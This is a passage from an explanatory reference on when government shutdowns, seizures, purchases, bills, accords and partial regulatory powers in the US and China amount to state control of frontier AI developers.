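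This argument is right about what the owners have lost, but their loss does not prove that the government has gained the power to manage the company. If officials demand only that the models be switched off permanently, they have closed the company without taking over its management.

A government can use a shutdown to manage the company by setting terms for lifting the order. Requiring the company to fix the fault that prompted the order is ordinary regulation. The government moves towards control if it also demands a different chief executive, a say in the next training run or service to a particular customer. A company that can't survive without permission to operate may have to accept all of these, much as General Motors had to accept a new chief executive in return for loans.

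The more money a company has, the longer it can resist an order to shut down its models. A complete shutdown would have cost Anthropic about $5.3 billion in revenue every 30 days at the rate reported in August. The company held far more than that in cash, so it could have survived a few weeks of lost revenue. But it also had to meet its computing commitments, and its researchers and investors might have left long before the cash ran out. A smaller developer could be forced to give in within a month.

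The hardest case to judge is a permanent requirement for government approval of every new model. Drug makers face such a requirement and still run their own businesses, because regulators apply published standards and the companies choose which drugs to develop. An AI developer under a similar system would also keep its own management. But if officials could refuse approval for any reason, with no standards and no effective appeal, they could use each approval to influence decisions unrelated to safety.

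An order to withdraw or shut down models probably amounts to state control of a company when it covers all or nearly all of the company's models, the company can't outlast it, and the government uses its control over whether the models can run to make most of the company's important decisions. A week-long shutdown of every model during a cyberattack would not qualify, because it would be temporary and the government would be asking only for an end to the attack. An indefinite shutdown that the government would lift only for a chief executive it chose, and only while he followed its plans for training and sales, would qualify as soon as the board complied.

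## Taking the models, the staff and the computers

An order to shut down a model gives a government nothing it can use. To run the model itself or build the next one, the government has to take the developer's models, staff or computers, and which of these it takes determines how much of the developer's work it can continue.

### What the work depends on

The weights are the easiest part to take. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills about 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes

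(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. To use the copy, the government also needs software that runs the model and enough chips for the number of people it wants to serve.

To train a successor, the government would also need the training code, the datasets, the records of earlier experiments, much more computing power and people who know how to combine them. Some of the data has to be collected continually. As jhallard explains, developers feed their users' preferences, feedback and unusual requests back into training. A government that seized a developer and closed its public service would lose this source of data.

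| What the government takes | What it can then do | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Run today's model | Everything it did before |
| Every copy of the weights | Decide who uses today's model | Train another model |
| Code, data and experimental records as well | Attempt a successor | Rebuild from its staff's memory |
| The data centres as well | Attempt a successor on a large scale | Rent computers elsewhere, if anyone will supply them |

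The table has no row for the staff because the government can't take them in the same way. Short of a military draft, the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude would stop it from ordering researchers to stay.

### Copying the weights or taking custody

If an intelligence agency copies Claude and does nothing more, it gains a capability, but Anthropic loses only exclusive possession of that one model. Anthropic can still sell, change or replace Claude, and the state has not taken over any of the ten management decisions.

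Exclusive custody means the government holds every working copy of the model and the company can run it only with permission. This is hard to arrange because developers run their models in many data centres, some owned by cloud companies or located in other countries, and nobody can prove that no spare copy exists. The practical test is whether the company's engineers can start the model without asking an official.

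A government can guard a company's model weights without taking custody of them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined states without government help. In 2024 no developer met even the third of RAND's five security levels, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). A government might therefore supply guards and secure buildings. The guards are a service to the company as long as it decides who may use the model, but the state has custody if the guards can turn away the company's own engineers.

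Custody of one model gives the government control over that model's release, rules of use and customers. The company still chooses its leaders, raises its own money and can train other models. A rule that put every new model into state custody when training ends would be much more serious, because the company would be training models for the government to run. I would still place it just short of a takeover if managers could choose what to train and whether to train at all, though few investors would pay for training on those terms.

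### Would a seized lab still work?

jhallard's main argument against seizure is that much of what makes a lab successful is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that nobody has written down. No recipe exists for a frontier model. Researchers choose settings for expensive training runs under time pressure, and sometimes can't explain why a run went well or badly. A handful of people can make the difference between a leading lab and an average one.

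Those people can easily leave. California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and many senior researchers are already rich. In jhallard's imagined case, the government forces a lab to retrain a model. The damage begins before anyone resigns, as people stop working late, communicate more formally and write documents to protect themselves. Then three or four important researchers leave within a month. Their teams need reorganising, other projects slow down, customers notice that the product is falling behind, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

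This is one insider's thought experiment, and jhallard's real example supports only part of it. Meta hired leading researchers from its competitors at enormous salaries, but by early 2026 it had not regained a place among the top American labs. That suggests it is hard to build a good team from individuals. A government that seized a whole lab would already have a team, and could leave its managers in place, as Truman did at the steel mills.

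The argument also depends on the staff having somewhere better to go. When OpenAI's employees threatened to resign in 2023, Microsoft had offered to hire them. If the government took over every American developer, or made their methods secret, a researcher who resigned might have to leave the field. Some researchers might even prefer a state project. According to Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders Unveils Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence* (2026), several employees of leading AI companies endorsed a bill that would pause advanced development and put it under a new federal department. Their support doesn't mean they would work for the government, but it shows that not all researchers with strong convictions will resist the state.

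The larger challenge to jhallard's argument is that models can do some of the staff's work. Most daily work at a lab is software development, and better models already speed it up. jhallard mentions reports that xAI's staff used Claude to write code until Anthropic cut them off. As models take over more of the research, a government that seizes the weights and the computers will depend less on the staff.

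How much this helps the government depends on how human and machine work fit together. Suppose models do a share *s* of the research and a fraction *q* of the staff resign. If the two kinds of work simply add up, the lab loses

*q*(1 − *s*)

of its output. When 40% of the staff leave, a lab whose models do a quarter of the work loses 30% of its output, and one whose models do four fifths loses only 8%. But if every project needs a person to choose the experiment and judge the result, people are the bottleneck. The lab then loses 40% in both cases, however much work the models do.

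jhallard's account of training runs, with its emphasis on luck and judgement, fits the bottleneck better. On the other hand, researchers who work through AI agents leave a written record of their instructions, failed attempts and results, so less of their knowledge remains unwritten. The tacit-knowledge argument is still a good reason to expect a seized lab to slow down. It is a weaker reason to expect collapse than it was when people wrote all the code, and it will weaken further if models learn to choose good experiments.

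A government can have complete authority over a company that is getting worse, so none of this shows that the state would lack control. But staff who can credibly threaten to leave limit the government's authority, because it may have to give way to them. If the company declines quickly, a forecaster may have to decide whether it was still a frontier AI developer on the day the takeover was complete.

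### Compulsory purchase

The US government can take private property for public use, but the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation. Courts interpret "public use" broadly, and national defence would easily qualify. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. An AI company's model weights, code and training methods would probably count as trade secrets.

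The main obstacle is legal authority, because after *Youngstown* a president needs a law from Congress to seize a company, and the general statutes on compulsory purchase mostly cover land. Part of the Selective Service Act, one of the two seizure laws that Truman declined to use in 1952, still exists. It lets the president take over and operate a plant whose owner refuses a priority order for the armed forces. But Congress wrote it for "articles or materials", and a developer would argue that access to a model is neither, so a new law would be much safer for the government.

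Compensation normally equals the property's fair market value, and courts measure the owner's loss, not the government's gain. Copying a model is therefore much cheaper for the government than taking every copy. If the army keeps a secret copy for its own use, the company can still sell the model and may have lost little, whereas a company left with no copy can claim the value of the sales it can no longer make.

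A temporary seizure can be expensive too. During the Second World War, the US Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha. The company had no other plant, so it lost its customers. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate the company for any lasting loss of that business, as well as for the use of the building and machines. An AI developer could make the same claim if its customers moved to competitors while the government held its data centres.

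### The price of a trillion-dollar developer

Take a developer valued at $1.4 trillion. The government could buy existing shares from investors, or it could pay the company for new ones. Buying a fraction *f* of the existing shares costs *f* × $1.4 trillion. With new shares, the government's money adds to the company's value, so the price is

*P* = *f* × $1.4 trillion / (1 − *f*).

| Stake | Existing shares | New shares |
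|---|---|---|
| 5% | $70 billion | About $74 billion |
| 51% | $714 billion | About $1.46 trillion |
| 100% | $1.4 trillion | Not possible |

Acquiring 51% through new shares costs more than buying the whole company from its owners, although the company would then hold the $1.46 trillion. Even $714 billion is about a tenth of annual federal spending. These prices also assume that the market value stays the same. Shareholders usually want a premium for selling control. The threat of a seizure could push the price down, and the owners would then ask a court to ignore the fall.

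A government that bought ordinary shares in OpenAI or Anthropic might still not control the company. A compulsory purchase law could instead target the single share through which Anthropic's trust elects most of the board. That share carries no claim on profits, so its market value might be close to zero. Taking it would be the cheapest way to gain a board majority, but other shareholders would probably sue over the damage to their own investments, and a judge would decide how much the government had to pay.

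Sanders's wealth fund bill would avoid the purchase price by making companies pay a tax in shares. At this valuation, a tax of half the company's shares would cost its shareholders $700 billion. They would certainly argue in court that the tax amounts to a taking.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can keep an invention secret even if a private company made it with its own money. The process starts when someone applies for a patent:

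1. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies.
2. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent.
3. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly.
4. The inventor can seek compensation for the damage. Anyone who deliberately reveals the invention risks up to two years in prison.

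Roughly 6,000 secrecy orders have been in force in recent years. They would give the government little control over a frontier AI developer, because developers protect their weights and most valuable training methods as trade secrets and don't have to apply for patents on them. Even if an order applied, it could only stop a company from publishing or selling an invention, not make it build anything or hand over its models.

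### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The strongest American precedent for a state monopoly over a technology is the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946. It transferred the wartime atomic bomb programme to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed. Under the Act:

- the government owned all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction;
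- the commission owned the plants that produced it, apart from small research facilities;
- nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons or for producing the material, and owners of existing patents could claim compensation;
- information about weapons, production and atomic power was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless the commission released it.

That last rule would be the most important one for AI. Under a similar law, a researcher could resign from a state lab but could not legally use his knowledge at another company. The courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows this. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after others published similar information.

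Under the monopoly, the government could still contract private companies to run its plants. General Electric operated the plutonium works at Hanford, and Union Carbide operated plants at Oak Ridge. Both remained private companies with their own boards, because atomic work was only one part of their business. A similar monopoly on AI would leave the board of a company that only develops AI with little to decide.

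Congress also had an easier task in 1946 than it would have now. The government had paid for nearly all the atomic plants during the war, so the Act mostly kept private companies out of an industry that the state had built. Private companies built the AI industry, so under an equivalent law the government would have to take it from them and pay them for it. Congress relaxed the atomic monopoly in 1954 by allowing private reactors under licence, and in 1964 by allowing private ownership of the nuclear material.

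Another difference between weights and uranium is that weights can be copied in 27 minutes. Chips are more like uranium. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each category of internationally controlled nuclear goods. A government that wanted a monopoly on frontier AI would probably find it easier to start with the computers.

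### Forfeiture under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or could disempower humanity, according to their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold, covering systems that match human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. Some people would say existing models already do this.

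The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives the threshold for the pause as 10²⁵ calculations in training. Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵. The pause would therefore apply at half the training computation of a model from three years earlier, and every frontier developer would have to halt its main research.

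The new department could order companies to modify dangerous systems, disconnect them from the internet or disable them. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a company that broke the law could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit the intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty". A Hong Kong news report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, adds that the government could dissolve the company. Decision-makers could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other employees who broke the law could be barred from the industry for ten years.

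Forfeiture would be far cheaper for the government than compulsory purchase, since courts generally don't require compensation for property taken lawfully as a penalty. But the Constitution forbids excessive fines, so a company could argue that losing its most valuable model was out of proportion to the offence.

The state would own the weights after a forfeiture, but the bill is meant to stop anyone from using banned systems, and the department would supervise their destruction. A dissolved company would also have no management to take over. The pause and the approval rules are more relevant to control, because they would give the department a veto over training runs and releases at companies that obeyed the law. If officials used that veto to choose a company's leaders or products, the case would start to resemble a takeover, but nothing in the sponsors' descriptions gives them that role.

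Landes reports that both versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were in committee in November. Like Sanders's wealth fund bill, they will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them. HK01 reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, has asked the incoming Democratic majority to make a pause its priority on the first day.

### The bills that mention "potential nationalization"

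Two other texts mention nationalisation by name. One is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would set up a programme in the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems. Developers could not deploy such a system without taking part, and breaking the rules would cost them at least $1 million a day.

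The programme would also have to draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. That requirement would not authorise officials to take a share, a model or a building, and Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could act on their advice.

A less famous provision would have a more direct effect by requiring developers to give the Energy Department, on request, the materials it needs for testing, which could include their code, training data and model weights. The government could then hold copies of the country's most capable models under an ordinary safety programme. Holding copies would not amount to taking the models from their developers, but it would complete most of the technical work of a later seizure.

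Senator Blackburn's broader draft bill uses the same words about nationalisation and should be read the same way. Her office's section-by-section summary describes a programme with the same name as Hawley and Blumenthal's, also in the Energy Department, that would evaluate advanced systems and collect data on how likely they are to escape control.

| Bill | What the state could take | Power over management | Status |
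|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Assets connected with violations | Veto over advanced training and releases | In committee in November 2026 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Copies of code, data and weights for testing | No deployment without testing | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Blackburn | Not clear from the summary | Evaluation, with nationalisation as an option to study | Draft |

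### A central project that takes the computers

A government could end private work on frontier AI by building its own project and claiming the computing power that companies need, even if it took none of their shares, model weights or offices.

Hastings-Woodhouse examines a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development into one project under its direct control. She suggests that the Defense Production Act might be enough. The president would use priority orders and his power to allocate scarce goods to secure the necessary computers, leaving nobody else able to carry out a frontier training run. She writes that this could resemble nationalisation in practice without literally being it, and acknowledges that experts dispute whether the Act can support such a plan without approval from Congress or the courts.

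Losing a large share of its computing power would badly hurt a company. Suppose a developer has 100 units and uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research and training. If the state project takes 40, the developer could keep serving all its customers and stop research and training, but its products would become obsolete. Or it could continue research and training at full speed and cut the computing power for customers by two thirds, losing revenue that pays for training.

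jhallard estimates that the government could reassign existing data centres within weeks if the new user were able to run them, while redirecting orders for new chips would take months or years. Another of Sanders's bills, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would slow private developers' growth by making computers scarcer, but it would not transfer any to the state.

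Belfield describes a gentler route, in which the United States and its allies would form a partnership with the companies, start with a pilot project, gradually increase the investment and later bring in the remaining projects. Access to advanced chips would be the main incentive to join. He expects the cost of training to encourage companies to join as well, because a frontier training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, which almost no company could afford. Building such institutions could take years or decades.

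There is a good case for calling the compulsory version nationalisation, because an activity that private companies used to carry out would belong to the state alone, as atomic energy did after 1946. The companies' owners would keep their shares but lose the business that made them valuable. Researchers would follow the computers into the state project, so the government might end up with most of a developer's staff without giving its board an order. Someone looking only for share purchases or new chief executives would miss this.

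The case against calling this nationalisation is that the state would be running only its own project. Each developer's board could still choose the chief executive, sell existing models, move into other products or close the company. The government would have stopped the company from doing one very important thing, but could not direct what it did instead. Similarly, a company that loses its suppliers to a stronger buyer may go bankrupt, but its own managers are still in charge when it does.

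Both descriptions can be right. The government would have nationalised frontier AI development as an activity, while private managers would still run the companies, though with much less to manage. A developer deprived of its resources does not meet the threshold for nationalisation, which is dominant, largely exclusive government authority over a company's management. Even here, then, predicting a government-led project is different from predicting a takeover.

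The judgement changes when a developer has to join the project to survive. If it only supplies researchers under a contract it can end, its managers still run it. But if its researchers, weights and remaining computers move into the project, a government-appointed director decides what they train and release, and the company can't withdraw them, then the state effectively controls the developer. The old board keeps control of only a bank account and some office leases. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give an expert board binding authority over the project's new training runs. Whoever appoints that board and can dismiss the director would hold the powers that the developer's own board used to have.

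## Many partial powers held at once: the United States and China

A government may hold several smaller powers over a developer without moving its models, staff or computers. It might test models before release, license exports, vet researchers and buy a large share of the company's output. Enough of these powers together might amount to running the company, though no single one does.

### A forecast of gradual control

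Cheng and Katzke's 2024 account of soft nationalisation describes such a build-up in detail. They expected worries about national security to drive it, with an outright takeover only as a last resort. They sorted the possible powers, which they called policy levers, into thirteen sets, most of them running from mild to severe. The sets fall into four groups:

- management, from monitoring and resident officials to government-appointed directors and executives;
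- operations, from a duty to report large training runs to a ban on them, with similar scales for customers, uses and computing power;
- security, including clearances, classified research, cybersecurity rules and a federal off switch;
- finance, from a minority stake or a cap on profits to a full buyout.

One of their scenarios, set in 2029, illustrates what they call medium control. American intelligence agencies learn that China is developing swarms of AI-controlled drones. The US government then requires the labs to devote substantial resources to military work, requires key researchers to get security clearances, appoints directors to the labs' boards and introduces permits for advanced chips. The order to do military work is a power to direct. But the scenario doesn't specify how many directors the government appoints, or whether it can overrule a board that rejects a project, so the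 government could be either taking over the labs or acting as a very demanding customer.

Cheng and Katzke told a sceptical reader that the government probably wants control over only some matters, such as cybersecurity, weapons and China's access to the technology. If they are right, the build-up of government powers could stop well short of a takeover. The reader thought that a government sufficiently worried about superintelligence would get around the legal and economic obstacles. They disagree mainly about how alarmed officials will become, which can't be determined from a list of the government's powers.

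### Early access without a licence

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told several agencies to design a voluntary system for testing new models. It works in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of a model's hacking ability, whether it is a "covered frontier model".
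2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select trusted partners for early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government may see a model well before the public does. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

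The order states that nothing in its section on model testing authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. This gives developers only limited protection, because the order also preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5.

The agencies had 60 days to design the system. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a blog post and so a weaker source, reports that the White House went through the finished framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The public had still not seen it on 9 September, when advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Because both the tests and the framework were confidential, outsiders could hardly tell how voluntary the system was in practice. The Cairo Review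 essay mentions reports that several AI executives believed officials expected early access and regular consultation, whatever the order said.

### The accord and Clayton's office

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the arrangement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method.

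Most of the accord's oversight arrangements were still only planned in early December. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also aimed to set minimum standards and hold the board committees' first compliance reviews by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Even once these arrangements are in place, the auditors and committees will report within the companies, and the accord gives no official the power to overrule a board.

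In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies. The other members he named include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) noted that the appointment's effect on the industry was unclear because Congress had passed no broad law on AI.

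*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the force had adopted its charter. The force started on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026).

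Clayton's office matters mainly because of the people it brings together, rather than any authority of its own. A developer that ignored the office's request for an incident report would not obviously be breaking a law, but it would be refusing officials who also influence military contracts, consumer protection cases and intelligence work.

| Group of levers | Main steps affecting frontier developers by early December 2026 | Binding? |
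|---|---|---|
| Management | Auditors and board committees promised under the accord | No |
| Operations | Restriction on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon systems | Yes, though the restriction lasted 18 days |
| Security | Early access for testing, and requests to report incidents | No |
| Finance | Talks about a stake in OpenAI | No agreement |

Cheng and Katzke were right that the government would become more involved without setting up a central project. At times it has also pulled back. Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which included reporting requirements for developers, on his first day back in office in January 2025. The June order asked for a third as much testing time as its draft had, and the Commerce Department withdrew its restriction on Fable 5. On 4 December AP reported no clear consensus in Congress on what an AI law should contain.

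The process has also been partly improvised. The Cairo Review essay describes officials, developers and cloud companies working out during the dispute who could make decisions about Fable 5. It predicts that each such crisis will leave the government with more influence, which is plausible, but one crisis is weak evidence for a trend.

### Five Chinese methods

The Cairo Review essay argues that "state steering" describes China better than nationalisation does. In this view, Beijing can shape what AI companies do through permits, party channels, purchasing and computing power, so it has little reason to buy them. Five of Beijing's methods have affected companies that develop leading Chinese models.

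**Special management shares** are China's version of the golden share, usually about 1% of a company. In April 2021 three state bodies, acting through a joint company, took 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes TikTok and the Doubao AI models. They gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The Financial Times later reported that their director could vote on strategy, investment and senior appointments. But he could not outvote the other two directors, and the stake gave the state no votes at ByteDance's parent company.

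**Party committees** are branches of the Communist Party inside companies. Party rules call for a branch wherever at least three party members work. After regulators ordered ByteDance to close a popular joke app in April 2018, its founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to strengthen the party's work in the company and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The episode changed ByteDance's hiring and content rules, but regulators applied the pressure, so it is hard to say how much the committee contributed.

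**Model registration** gives the Chinese state a veto over releases. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register any public generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, after the government approved a first group of models. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so approval was common, but that total excludes any models that regulators rejected or companies withheld.

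In March 2025 The Information reported that some employees of the AI developer DeepSeek could not travel abroad freely and had handed over their passports. It also reported that officials in DeepSeek's home province were screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. The Information relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether officials ordered the travel limits or DeepSeek adopted them to please the government.

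**Control over computing power** comes partly from supplying it and partly from restricting which chips companies can buy. The Cairo Review essay describes state-owned companies building large computing centres, and a five-year plan under which the government buys and leases computing services and monitors their use nationally. The restrictions are easier to tie to particular companies. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. This overruled the companies on how to spend part of their budgets, though they could still choose other chips.

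| Method | Company | Decision affected | Kind of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special management share | ByteDance subsidiary | Choosing the board | One vote in three |
| Party committee | ByteDance | Hiring, rules on content | Influence, alongside a regulator's order |
| Model registration | Baidu | Releasing a model | Veto |
| Travel limits | DeepSeek | Staff, raising capital | Unclear |
| Computing power | ByteDance, Alibaba | Budget | Veto |

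### Does Beijing already run its labs?

Some American analysts believe that China has effectively nationalised its AI companies. Perhaps the best evidence for this view is the case of Ant Group, a financial company affiliated with the AI developer Alibaba. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. Ant reorganised under their supervision, and in January 2023 its founder, Jack Ma, gave up voting control. If the state could achieve that without owning Ant, it could presumably do the same at an AI developer.

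Chinese executives also rarely defy the government in public. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is evidence that an American developer could say no. The lack of similar refusals in China could mean that companies never dare to refuse, or that officials seldom ask for anything the companies strongly oppose.

DeepSeek's choice of chips is one of the few visible tests of state control over the company. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips for training and Huawei's for running the model. The state's preference was strong enough to make DeepSeek try training on Huawei's chips, and apparently to delay the model, but not to stop the company from returning to Nvidia's.

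The Cairo Review essay gives a reason for such restraint. Chinese labs depend on talented engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, so a lab that mainly served officials might fall behind even with plenty of state computers. The essay also finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. If the Chinese government ran these labs, its armed forces would probably use them more, although military work is easy to hide.

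On this evidence, the Chinese state's authority is probably dominant where it chooses to intervene, especially on releases and politically sensitive output. It is not largely exclusive, because companies seem to make most decisions about products, research and executives without asking the state. Officials could not choose a parent company's chief executive or decide a model's purpose in any of the five cases.

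Beijing could very likely go further at short notice, but a power that a government could acquire is different from one it already holds. The British Parliament could have taken control of British Steel at any time before April 2025, but Jingye ran the company until Parliament acted. According to the essay, even in a crisis Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing, controlled computing power and direct instructions, "without changing the nameplate on the door".

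### When partial powers add up

Even a veto over all ten management decisions would not by itself give a government the power to direct the company. If the company won't propose what the government wants, the two are deadlocked, and the company is left with its old budget, its old models and no chief executive.

A developer with huge computing bills can't withstand a long deadlock, though, because it has to keep raising capital and releasing products. A government that could block both would therefore be in a much stronger position than a government that could block only one of them.

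Dependence on the state has a similar effect without any formal veto. The Cairo Review essay lists what American developers need from the government: chips, electricity, permits, contracts and access to foreign markets. Suppose officials make a demand that would cost a company *c* to meet. If the company refuses, it could suffer several losses, *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on, and it thinks the government would carry out each threat with probability *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. A company that considers only the money gives in if

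*c* < *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + *p*₃*L*₃ + …

Suppose that meeting a government demand would cost a company $8 billion, while refusing could lose it contracts worth $3 billion, chips worth $5 billion and permits worth $4 billion. If three agencies act separately and each has a 50% chance of retaliating, the expected loss from refusing is $6 billion, so the company refuses. If one office coordinates the agencies and raises each chance to 90%, the expected loss is $10.8 billion, so the company complies, even though no agency has gained a new power. An office such as Clayton's could therefore increase the government's control without ever issuing a binding order. By early December, there was no public evidence that Clayton's office had coordinated threats of this kind.

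The sum can overstate the danger. Losses overlap, because a permit for a data centre is worth little to a company that can't get chips. Courts can also make a threat less credible, as the California ruling for Anthropic did. The company in the example would still refuse any demand that cost it more than $10.8 billion. Replacing its chief executive or abandoning its main research might well cost that much.

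Repeated demands are harder to predict. The government can repeat its threats after the company gives in, and ten demands of $8 billion each could cost the company far more than one refusal. A company that expects this has a reason to refuse the first demand, but one that treats each demand as the last may give up control of most of its important decisions without ever facing a choice that looks like a takeover.

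A government's partial powers amount to a takeover when the company can no longer refuse its demands on most important matters, including who leads the company. American developers had not reached that point in early December 2026. Anthropic, for example, could still refuse the Pentagon's terms. Chinese developers may be closer, because they have fewer ways to resist officials in court.

### Regulation under another name

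A common objection to the term "soft nationalisation" is that it can stretch to cover ordinary regulation. A reader of Cheng and Katzke's essay pointed out that most American industries are heavily regulated without being softly nationalised. Cheng and Katzke agreed that the label did not fit many of their individual levers, particularly monitoring and oversight.

Three industries show how much power a government can have without running the companies:

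| Company | What the government can do | What managers still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Large American bank | Station examiners on site, set capital requirements, remove executives for misconduct | Whom to lend to, who becomes chief executive |
| Electricity utility | Set prices, approve large investments, require service to all customers in an area | Daily operations, hiring, leadership |
| Defence contractor | Vet staff, license exports, demand priority for its orders | Leadership, bids, research of its own |

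Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, gets nearly three quarters of its sales from the US government, a far larger share than any leading AI developer is known to get. Its board still chooses its chief executive. It would be hard to count the voluntary accord of September 2026 as soft nationalisation without also counting the government's relationship with Lockheed Martin or any large bank.

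Banking also has a clear line between regulation and a takeover. Examiners had supervised Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, for years while its managers ran it. On 10 March 2023 the authorities closed it and put a federal agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, in charge. By the following Monday a new chief executive was running its successor. The old managers lost their authority in a single day, so they had evidently kept it through years of inspections and capital rules.

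The term is still useful for describing a trend across many powers, as long as readers don't treat it as a finding about who runs a company. The Cairo Review essay uses it in roughly this way when it predicts that American developers will come to resemble defence contractors, which are privately owned but depend on the state.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, thinks the distinction between hard and soft forms of nationalisation matters much less. By "soft" he means government stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He argues that both rest on the dangerous premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets, and that both would let politicians influence what models can say. To show that a small formal power can be enough, he cites the Trump administration's use of its special share in US Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant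 open.

That example supports his warning about partial powers, because the government changed an important decision at a company it did not run. The two forms are still not equivalent, because US Steel lost one dispute over one plant, while a company under state management would have no right to dispute such decisions. A profit-sharing deal without votes would be soft nationalisation by Thierer's definition but would not transfer any of the ten decisions.

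Thierer also draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board in the late 1970s. The board decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge. Yet Kahn concluded that the airlines had captured the board, which was protecting them from competition, and he helped to abolish it. A government can therefore hold many powers over an industry whose companies still largely get their way. An American government that came to rely on two or three AI developers for its defence might find it as hard to refuse them as they would to refuse the government.

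## Judging a case step by step

The threshold of dominant, largely exclusive authority is easier to apply to new events when broken into smaller questions. The procedure below is this reference's own illustration, and no court, statistics office or forecasting site uses it. It won't settle a hard case, but it lets two people who disagree find the step where their answers differ.

### The five steps

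1. **Identify the company and the instrument.** Write down which legal entity is involved, and which law, order, contract or share agreement is supposed to have given the state its power.
2. **Read the instrument itself.** News reports often leave out the limits, exceptions and end dates.
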